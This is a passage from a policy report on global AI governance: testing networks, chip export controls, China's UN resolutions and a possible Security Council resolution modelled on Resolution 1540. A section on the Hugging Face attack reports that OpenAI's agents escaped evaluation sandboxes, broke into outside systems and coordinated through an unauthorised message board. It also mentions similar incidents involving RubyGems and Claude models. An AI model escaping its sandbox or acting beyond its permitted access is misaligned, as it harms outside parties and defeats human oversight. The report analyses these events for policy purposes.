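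Kenya's experience shows that joining a testing group does not solve this by itself. In the third exercise, its institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, translated and scored material in Kiswahili, and contributed to the analysis of the hacking tests. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. The same is true of Canada, a much richer country, so money is not the only explanation. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

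The objection is strong against any text requiring every state to test frontier models, but weaker against a common report format. A small regulator could read a report from Singapore or London and ask informed questions without running the test itself. Several states could also share an institute, as the EU's members do with the AI Office. French testers advise institutes with few resources to first identify the decision a test should inform, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

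Countries without large institutes can also supply language skills that the leading institutes lack. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the Network, so Singapore's institute had to handle the Hindi tests. A UN programme that paid for testers in more countries would give developing states a practical reason to support the framework, and those testers would find failures that English-speaking testers miss.

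## Export controls on AI chips

Safety institutes test models that developers have already trained. Export controls on AI chips take effect earlier, by limiting who can get enough hardware to train such models. The other club texts are mostly voluntary, but an exporter that breaks the chip rules can face fines or criminal charges.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy software, and a stockpile loses much of its value within a few years as faster chips come out. Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind, so a government can restrict them without affecting phones, cars or ordinary computers.

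Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced kind. Japanese firms supply other essential machines and materials, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory the chips use. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each of the goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three companies. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea work together, they can control the supply without anyone else's agreement.

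### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it usually refused them. It applies the rules to many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can stop TSMC from making a chip for a Chinese customer. Since November 2023 sales to Chinese companies' offices and data centres outside China have also needed a licence, a requirement that American officials confirmed in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

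America's partners have mostly controlled chipmaking machines. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and in September 2023 it began to require licences for some older ones. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. The Dutch and Japanese rules do not name China, but officials can still block sales to it by refusing licences. Taiwan put the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted customers in June 2025.

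In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most countries, including several EU members, faced limits on how many chips they could import. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* recounts. Industry and American partners and allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule was the closest any government has come to a worldwide system for allocating chips, and resentment among middle-tier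 countries helped to end it.

Washington then loosened its rules on sales to China itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences, said in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it would no longer presume a refusal for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. It would instead judge each application separately, on several conditions. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold in the United States or delay American orders. An independent American laboratory had to check each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and the exporter had to list any remote users linked to China, Russia or six other places.

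According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the chips also incurred a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s ended up in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Chinese companies can still apply for a chip that the United States once refused to sell them, but their own government has become one of the main obstacles.

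Two days later the United States tightened a different part of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries instead of buying them. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses advanced American chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold, as given by Morrison Foerster, is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

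The same rule requires a licence for chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk that somebody will divert the chips to China. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers, but exports to some countries outside China again need American permission, and the commerce secretary can add countries to the list.

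### Pax Silica

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a coalition on the whole supply chain. Seven countries (Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) signed its declaration when it began in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). India joined during the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). Ten more signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, brought the total to 24 in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. ITIF counted 25 by August.

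The non-binding Pax Silica declaration encourages members to work together on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, to invest in each other's production and to rely less on vulnerable suppliers. The European Commission signed it for the EU, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions resilient supply chains and new opportunities for European business but not China. The State Department openly aims to reduce global dependence on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

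One of the first practical projects is a system for certifying where chips and minerals come from, so that trusted shipments can clear customs faster. The State Department is offering $1 million to $50 million for each of three related agreements and plans to start with a pilot at Panama's ports.

Pax Silica differs from an export-control regime, in which governments agree on a list of goods and require licences to export them. Its members do not have to refuse chips to anyone, and membership gives them no right to buy chips. Singapore was among the first to sign the declaration, and less than a year later the United States put it on the list of countries that need a licence. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the initiative as drawing a political and material perimeter around the supply of chips. That may be its long-term effect, but for now American rules determine who is excluded.

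### Why a universal version would not work

The controls are useful to the coalition because they give its members more and better chips than China has. That advantage lasts only while China is outside the coalition. To keep the advantage under a UN text, UN members would have to approve excluding China, and China would refuse. It could veto a Chapter VII decision and stay out of a treaty. It has no veto in the General Assembly, but the sponsors would need a majority there, and the votes on China's own resolutions about technology suggest that the sponsors would lose.

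The sponsors could instead write a rule that treats every country alike. One version would let any state buy chips if it met certain conditions. China might accept that, but it could then meet the conditions and buy the chips, and the coalition would lose the advantage it was trying to protect. Another version would limit every country's computing power, which would constrain the United States most because it has far more than anyone else. As long as the main purpose is to stay ahead of China, any version that China could accept would defeat that purpose.

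The Wassenaar Arrangement is an older regime in which 42 states keep a common list of military and dual-use goods to control. It decides by consensus, so Russia, which is both a member and a target of controls, has been able to hold up additions to the list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its partners have introduced many of their newer controls on chips and quantum technology outside the group.

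The argument is weaker against controls with other purposes. American officials also say they want to prevent the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A rule that keeps large amounts of computing power from terrorists or reckless developers does not need to exclude any state, and governments have accepted similar duties before, including the export controls in Resolution 1540. The United States also offered to sell China a powerful chip, the H200, in return for checks on who used it, which shows that it does not insist on keeping China's access as low as possible.

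### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

China has already taken its complaint about export controls to the General Assembly. In 2021 it proposed the resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021) lists 27 sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 2021).

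The 78 votes in favor were 60% of those cast for or against, a narrow win by the Assembly's standards. Recommendations on international peace and security require two thirds, so the Assembly evidently treated the text as an ordinary question despite its title. The opposition came mainly from the United States and its allies, which include most of the countries that make advanced chips or the machines used to produce them.

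China brought the subject back in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022) begins by recalling the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and other weapons treaties. The nuclear treaty promises civil technology to states that give up the weapons, so China can present export controls as a breach of that kind of promise. In 2024 opponents forced a separate vote on one paragraph of the preamble, and the First Committee kept it by 87 votes to 53 with 22 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting. The sponsors that year included Nigeria and Rwanda, two of the three African countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

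The latest version of China's resolution urges states to promote cooperation on peaceful uses and to avoid restrictive measures inconsistent with their international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The Assembly adopted it in early December 2026, about two weeks after the new American rule on data centres. China's Foreign Ministry said it had again passed with a high vote, but gave no figures. According to Xinhua, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, linked the text to AI and to the widening technology gap between rich and poor countries. He also said the abuse of export controls to build a "technology iron curtain" was unpopular.

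The resolutions are not binding and have not changed American policy. The United States can say that its controls break no obligation. China disagrees and challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, but the United States maintains that other countries cannot review its national security decisions there. The resolutions' wording could also cause trouble for China, which imposed its own export controls on rare earths in 2025.

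Still, the votes indicate what would probably happen if a coalition sought UN approval for chip controls. China could offer its existing text, which has won a majority in several votes, as an amendment or a rival draft, and the coalition might end up with a new resolution against its policy. The coalition's best hope may be that governments do not vote strictly by bloc. Kazakhstan sponsored China's resolution in 2021 and joined Pax Silica in 2026, presumably because it wants both fewer restrictions and more investment.

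### Parts that could apply to everyone

Some of the mechanisms behind the export controls would be useful even if they were not used to exclude anyone. The table lists three possibilities and the drawbacks of each for the two main powers.

| Measure | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by cloud providers on large customers | Using information from the UN scheme to find and refuse Chinese customers | The privacy of its cloud companies' customers |
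| Reporting of very large computing clusters | Secrecy about its biggest clusters, including any that the military uses | Secrecy about how much computing power it has built despite the controls |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The right to refuse chips to a state that passes inspection, and freedom from inspection for its own developers | Freedom from inspection, and part of its plan to be self-sufficient |

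Customer checks are the easiest of the three. Banks already have to find out who their customers are, and a cloud provider could do the same for anyone who rents enough computing power to train an advanced model. Both of the 2026 American rules require such checks, but mainly to find links to China and other embargoed countries. A UN version would require checks on who the customer is and what the computing power is for, regardless of nationality.

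Banking offers a good precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, wrote the main international standards on customer checks against money laundering. In 2005 the Security Council strongly urged all states to apply them in Resolution 1617. China voted for the resolution two years before it joined the task force. It was evidently willing to support rules written by a Western group when they were aimed at criminals and terrorists rather than at China.

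China would worry that the United States could use the information to enforce its chip controls. Sponsors could reduce that fear by having each national government hold the records and share them only when there is evidence of a serious crime. The United States would give up very little, because it could continue its separate checks on Chinese ownership under its own law. It would object mainly to using the UN as the forum.

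Reporting large clusters raises harder questions about secrecy. Belfield proposes that chip companies and cloud providers tell governments who owns large numbers of advanced chips, and that governments share some of the totals. A first registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That might have been enough for an American alliance in 2024, but a worldwide registry would also need Huawei. In May 2025, Huawei's Ascend chips were already important enough that American officials warned companies against using them.

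The threshold could be much higher than the one in the American rule. At 40% of their top speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, 760 H200s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Belfield's national rules would apply. Finishing in 100 days would take nearly 30,000 H200s. A threshold somewhere below 30,000 would cover few companies outside the United States and China and leave most governments with nothing to report. Drafters would have to revise it as chips and training methods improved, so there is reason to leave the number to a technical body.

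Neither power would want to publish the locations of its most valuable computers. Foreign intelligence services can probably find most of them already, though, because clusters of this size need huge buildings and as much electricity as a town. Reporting only national totals would reveal less, and other countries might still learn from them that someone was preparing an unusually large training run.

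### Access in return for inspection

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is far more ambitious. It is based on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets states export nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if the goods are under international safeguards. Under the agreement, the producing countries would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safety rules. A state that failed could correct the problem and apply again.

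The system would grow in four stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and track its owners in a registry. Auditors would then check at random whether the chips were where the registry listed them. Manufacturers would later build security features into the chips, perhaps including a way to verify their location. Producers would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only in the last stage. Because chips go out of date quickly, a country that joined, stocked up and then expelled the inspectors would fall behind again.

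Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and domestic chip industries. It could also seem as unfair as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Countries that import many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent the conditions. China might see the agreement as another hostile act, though Belfield replies that it would at least offer China a way out of a complete ban.

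That reply is less convincing than it was in 2024. The ban is no longer complete, and the Chinese government has turned away many of the chips that the United States was willing to sell. Chinese companies clearly want more computing power, since they rent it abroad. But the Chinese government would decide whether to admit inspectors, and it seems to value independence from American suppliers more than a quick supply of H200s. Better chips might change its mind, but the United States is least willing to sell those.

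The nuclear treaty is also a poor model for AI inspections. It requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, which exempts the United States and China. Most frontier models come from those two countries, so an AI agency that exempted them would have very little to inspect. The United States would have to open its own developers to foreign inspectors in exchange for access to China's, but its current government will not even require testing by American officials.

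Taiwan presents another problem because it manufactures the chips but is not a UN member, and China considers it part of its own territory. Pax Silica avoided this problem with a separate joint statement from Taiwan, but that would not be possible in a treaty that China had to sign. The treaty could instead rely on American authority over chips made with American technology, but the United States would then be enforcing it against everyone else.

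Countries between the two powers might be the most interested in an agreement. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now depend on American licensing decisions, and they might prefer an agreement with published conditions to a list that one official can lengthen. They could ask in the General Assembly for clear and equal rules on access to chips, with customer checks to address American concerns about diversion. The United States would have little reason to agree unless diversion became much worse, because it would give up discretion that it uses as leverage.

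The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, settled most of the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before the UN General Assembly commended it in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. An agreement on AI chips would similarly need a deal between the United States and China before a General Assembly vote could achieve much. Even then, it could take a long time for every state to join. China denounced the nuclear treaty as discriminatory and did not join until 1992.

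## A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540

The Security Council can impose a rule on all 193 UN members at once, without the long wait for countries to join a treaty. It did this on 28 April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and smugglers. A similar resolution on AI would not need ratification, but any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it.

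### What Resolution 1540 requires

The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, less than three months after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly controlled governments, and only those that had joined. The Council wanted to reach private networks like Khan's wherever they operated.

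In the text, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, the Council first affirms that the spread of these weapons is a threat to international peace and security. This meets the condition in Article 39 of the UN Charter, so the Council can act under Chapter VII. It then "decides" that all states shall do three things:

1. Give no support of any kind to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use the weapons.
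2. Pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing so, and that also cover attempts, accomplices and financing.
3. Control the materials at home, which means accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders, and checking exports and the people who receive them.

States have considerable freedom in how they do this, because their laws must be "appropriate" and "effective" but the Council does not define either word.

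The Council also defined some terms for this resolution alone. A non-state actor is an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The "related materials" that states must control are substances, equipment and technology that are covered by a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list and that could help someone make or use the weapons.

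A committee of all 15 Council members monitors how states carry out Resolution 1540. The Council created it for two years and has kept renewing it, most recently until November 2032. The Council "decides" that states must pass laws, but only "calls upon" them to report to the committee. Most governments missed the six-month deadline for a first report, though more than 180 have now submitted one. The committee cannot punish a state that does nothing. The Council can take further decisions, but these again need the permanent members' consent.

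### The clauses rewritten for AI

The middle column of this table gives an invented AI version of each main clause.

| Resolution 1540 | Version for frontier AI | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The spread of the weapons threatens peace (preamble) | The use of AI to obtain the weapons threatens peace | Yes, but it is much harder to say this of frontier development in general |
| No support for non-state actors that seek the weapons (paragraph 1) | No supply of models, computing power or AI expertise to them | Yes |
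| Laws against making, acquiring or using the weapons (2) | Laws against using AI to do so | Yes, though existing laws should already cover most of this |
| Accounting for materials and guarding them (3a and 3b) | Guarding the weights of the most capable models | Only if the developer has not published them |
| Border checks (3c) | None | No, because weights travel over the internet |
| Controls on exports and end users (3d) | Identity checks on large cloud customers and on buyers of models without the usual safeguards | Partly, since a customer can lie about the purpose |
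| A committee and first reports within six months (4) | The same, with technical staff | Yes |
| No conflict with the weapons treaties (5) | The same | Yes, but there is no similar treaty on frontier AI |
| National control lists (6) | Lists of models or abilities | Poorly, because they would soon be out of date |
| Help for states that lack laws or resources (7) | The same, with help on testing | Yes |
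| Work with industry (8d) | The same | Yes, and it matters more, because companies hold almost everything that needs guarding |

The clauses about weapons transfer well to frontier AI, but those about materials do not. In 2004 the Council could rely on earlier agreement about what to forbid, because treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons outright and the Non-Proliferation Treaty banned nuclear weapons for all but five of its members. No treaty bans frontier models or defines which ones are dangerous, and hundreds of millions of people use them for ordinary work.

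The permanent members also have different interests this time. Resolution 1540 did not restrict their nuclear arsenals and called for controls that most of them already had. A resolution on frontier development would mainly affect companies in the United States and China, along with Mistral in France and Google DeepMind in Britain. Russia is the only permanent member without a leading developer.

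### Whether a lawful AI company is a non-state actor

OpenAI is a private company, so in ordinary speech it is a non-state actor, but whether it counts as one under Resolution 1540 depends on whether it acts under a state's "lawful authority". A vaccine manufacturer with a licence to handle a dangerous pathogen has that authority, so the bans on non-state actors do not apply to its licensed work. Its government must still make it guard the pathogen.

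Most frontier developers have no licence to build models, because most governments do not issue one. If "lawful authority" means express permission, a ban on frontier development by non-state actors would immediately outlaw most of the industry. If it only means that no law forbids the work, the ban would apply to nobody until a government passed such a law. Drafters would do better to use "developers" for companies that must take precautions and "non-state actors" for people who want weapons.

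A company could still count as a non-state actor for a particular activity. A developer that knowingly sold a group help with making nerve gas would have no state's authority for that sale, even if the rest of its business was lawful. An AI agent fits the definition less well, because it isn't an individual and the law doesn't treat it as an entity with duties of its own. A rule about escaped agents therefore has to be addressed to the companies that run them.

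### Weights, computing power or capability

A file of model weights is the closest equivalent to a stock of uranium. A company can restrict access to the file and record who opens it. But a thief can copy the file without removing the original, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Once a developer publishes the weights, guarding them serves no purpose. A duty to protect weights would therefore have to exempt published models, however capable, or restrict publication. China would probably resist a restriction, since it promotes open-source models at the UN.

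Governments could already apply Resolution 1540 to model weights to some extent. If a state put the weights of certain models on its national control list because they could help someone produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the resolution's duties to secure the weights and control their export would arguably apply. The Biden administration listed the weights of some very large models in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration never enforced that rule.

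Computing power is easier to find and count, and few companies make the chips. Controlling it makes sense if the aim is to supervise the training of frontier models. Such controls do little to stop a terrorist from misusing a finished model, which may take only a subscription or a rented server.

Capability is closest to the actual danger, since a government worries about a model that can help a novice grow a pathogen regardless of how many operations went into training it. But a capability can't be physically secured, and the same ability may help a vaccine researcher. Test scores also depend on how hard the testers try, as the institutes' joint exercises showed. Capability works better as a trigger, with developers required to add safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Each state would then decide what counts as an adequate test, much as each decides under Resolution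 1540 what counts as an effective law.

### A broad version and a narrow one

The two versions below are invented. In the broad one, the Council would make every state regulate frontier development:

> *Decides* that all States shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to assess the risk of severe harm, to secure those models, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they cannot keep within tolerable limits;

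Such a resolution would turn the companies' promise at Seoul into a duty for all 193 UN members. The Council would first have to find that frontier AI development, or at least unregulated development, threatens international peace. The United States and China would then be describing some of their most valuable companies as part of that threat.

The narrow version is about weapons:

> *Decides* that all States shall prohibit any non-State actor from using AI to develop, acquire or use nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, or other weapons capable of causing mass casualties, and shall prohibit any person from knowingly assisting such use;
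>
> *Decides also* that all States shall take appropriate effective measures to ensure that developers and providers of AI models under their jurisdiction test for such use and guard against it;

The first paragraph adds little to Resolution 1540, which forbids the weapons however someone makes them. Planning a nerve gas attack with a chatbot's help should already be illegal in every country that has carried out the resolution. The new elements are radiological weapons and "other weapons capable of causing mass casualties". That phrase could cover a cyberattack that cuts off power to hospitals. It would need a tight definition, because some governments would be tempted to apply it to peaceful political opponents.

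The second paragraph would also require governments to make developers take precautions beforehand. A law against accomplices would not cover a developer whose model explains how to grow a pathogen, because the developer may have had no wish to help. The duty would be hardest to carry out for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards on their own computers. A government might reasonably meet it by requiring developers to test these models before publishing the weights, when they can still decide to withhold them.

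The 1540 Committee could achieve part of this without a new resolution. In Resolution 2325 of 2016, the Council asked the committee to take note of non-state actors' use of rapid advances in science and technology, so it could begin asking states what they do about AI-assisted weapons. The committee works by consensus, so a single member could block this, but adding a question to a form is easier to accept than new legal obligations.

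### The Council's record since 2023

None of the Council's meetings on AI has led to a binding decision. The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023) records that Britain held the first formal one on 18 July 2023, under an agenda item on both "opportunities and risks". Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI could be a defining moment for hate speech and disinformation, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Security Council Report, an organisation that monitors the Council, notes in its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) that Albania and the United Arab Emirates took up similar concerns at an informal meeting in December 2023.

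Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, chaired the second formal meeting on 19 December 2024. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk. He expected that even superintelligent systems would remain under human control, and wanted rules that did not hinder open-source models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University proposed an international network of public research centres. Russia warned against imposing Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

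In September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate on AI, at which any UN member may ask to speak. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi among the expected briefers.

On 31 December 2025, the last day of its Security Council term, Slovenia issued a joint statement with Denmark, France and Greece. The other eleven Council members did not join. The four promised to keep AI's implications for the Council's work under review (to "remain seized" of them). They took no position on AI governance, which the Stimson Center attributes to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in it. Denmark's and Greece's terms end in December 2026, so France will be the only one of the four on the Council from January 2027.

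The Council discussed AI again on 2 September 2026, in an informal dialogue that the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* mentions. It held its meeting on frontier risk three weeks later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of AI agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) when the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. The company later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

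OpenAI confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the real systems of outside companies during similar tests.

These events gave the Council a kind of evidence it had not had before, including when LeCun briefed it 21 months earlier. The Center on International Cooperation notes that, as the General Assembly opened, the UN's Scientific Panel published a brief describing how the agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told ambassadors that the agents had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human". Clement Delangue could speak as chief executive of the company they had attacked.

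The attack nevertheless fits the 1540 model poorly. A lawful company lost control of its own software during a test; no terrorist was involved and nobody was seeking a weapon. If the narrow version had been in force in July, OpenAI could have complied fully and the break-in could still have happened. The broad version would have required the US government to make OpenAI assess such a risk and secure its models. The attack did more than any other incident to bring frontier AI before the Council, but it supports the broad version, which is less likely to pass.

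### What the four speakers proposed

Bengio called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to Stanciuc. Licensing is close to the broad version, and would also settle whether a developer had lawful authority for its work. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.

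Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect companies of exaggerating the dangers to advertise their products, but said that independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved. He also criticized the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, telling the Council that "the race is not a law of nature".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a system for quickly reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of weaknesses. OpenAI's tests had caused the emergency two months earlier, which makes the proposals less persuasive. But they address what went wrong,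 and OpenAI has first-hand knowledge of it.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to the narrow version when he suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The other proposals were to develop ways to verify what frontier models can do and whether states keep their commitments, and to adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control and report incidents that affect global security. A Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could easily include the ban but not verification, because Resolution 1540 provides for no inspections.

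Delangue wanted more openness, which might mean requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents had done so that others could learn to defend themselves. Delangue said the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and recommended wider use of open-source tools. That advice conflicts with any clause that treats model weights as controlled material. A sponsor of the resolution would have to choose between openness and such controls, or restrict only the few models that tests had shown to be dangerous.

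All four speakers wanted some form of reporting or disclosure when things go wrong. Resolution 1540 is a weak model for this because states' reports under it describe their laws and arrive months or years later, while a warning about an escaped agent has to arrive within hours to be useful. The Council could also require states to notify one another of serious incidents, although the United States and China have not publicly settled how they would notify each other.

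### No draft on frontier AI

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a draft resolution or a presidential statement on frontier AI. A presidential statement isn't binding, but all 15 Council members must agree to it, so any member can block it.

The nearest thing to such a resolution was a presidential statement on terrorism, the Council's first on the subject in five years. Members were due to adopt it on 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports tense talks beforehand over references to particular groups and new language on technology. A binding duty to regulate AI would cause far more difficulty than a few phrases about technology in a non-binding text on terrorism. The Council has since returned to military uses of AI. A second *Security Council LIVE* report from Global Issues (2026) describes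 a meeting on 24 November about AI, drones and war.

### How the permanent members would probably vote

These predictions assume that France or Britain sponsors the text and that the present governments are still in office.

| Permanent member | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, if the text protects peaceful uses | Abstain |
| France | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Abstain, with a serious risk of a veto | Veto |
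| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Abstain, or yes if it helps to write the text | Veto |

The United States would almost certainly veto the broad version. The administration does not require licences or testing at home, and it rejects global governance, of which a Chapter VII decision is about the strongest form available to the UN. The US response to the narrow version is harder to predict. The United States proposed Resolution 1540, and President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. American diplomats could present a ban on AI-assisted biological terrorism as part of that effort. They would probably try to delete the paragraph on developers' precautions, or weaken its wording to "calls upon", and they would want to use the existing 1540 Committee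 instead of a new body for AI.

China voted for Resolution 1540 after the sponsors dropped a reference to intercepting suspicious cargoes. The preamble also says that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation in technology, a point China now makes about AI. If the narrow version included a similar sentence, China would have little reason to oppose it, though it might ask for an assurance that nobody could use the text to justify chip controls or to ban open-source models. On the broad version, China would have to weigh its support for UN rules against its reluctance to let the Council dictate domestic law. It could safely abstain if it expected the United States to veto it.

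Russia's position is the most difficult for a sponsor. Its deputy envoy, Alexander Repkin, told the Council on 23 September that AI belonged in specialised forums. He wanted the UN's permanent cybersecurity body to deal with AI-assisted computer attacks and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons to deal with military uses, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He also complained that France's background paper considered only AI's risks. These objections apply fully to the broad version, which would also take away the national control that Russia demands.

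They apply less to a narrow resolution on AI and terrorism. Russia voted for Resolution 1540 and has itself proposed a convention against chemical and biological terrorism, so a veto would be awkward. But it has vetoed a text of this kind before. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which a 1967 treaty already forbids. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, saying the draft should have covered all weapons in space. Russia could similarly object that a text on AI and terrorism leaves out military uses of AI.

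France and Britain would vote for both the narrow and the broad version. French developers already have to comply with the EU's AI Act, so even the broad version would change little for them. Britain has no comparable law and would have to pass one. The narrow version should not have trouble getting the nine votes it needs. Liberia has said the subject belongs in the Council, and Bahrain signed the Paris Call; both stay on the Council through 2027.

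A sponsor's best chance of getting the narrow text adopted would be to write it with the United States and consult China before showing it to anyone else. That might make Russia more reluctant to cast the only vote against it, though the vote on weapons in space suggests that Russia is prepared to do so.

### Whether the Council should legislate for the world

The Council normally deals with a particular war or state. It began to write general laws on 28 September 2001, when it adopted Resolution 1373, which obliges all states to act against the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 was the second important case, and several governments disliked the practice. India warned that it could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then a Council member, said the Council could not legislate for the world, but voted for the resolution.

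The objection is mainly about consent. A state can refuse to join a treaty, and its parliament can refuse to ratify one, but a Chapter VII decision binds every member state, including those that had no seat on the Council when it was adopted. Fifteen governments would be making law for the other 178, and the five permanent members could veto any rule they disliked. The law would also remain in force until the Council passed another resolution to repeal it, which any permanent member could veto.

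Governments mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. AI makes the problem worse in this respect, because most of the governments discussing it have no seat on the Council. Repkin made the same point when he said that the voices of Africa, Asia and Latin America would hardly be heard there and that a Western group would promote its own interests. Russia has a permanent seat and voted for Resolution 1540, so it is not a very convincing critic of the Council's privileges, but the complaint is sound and governments without those privileges are likely to share it.

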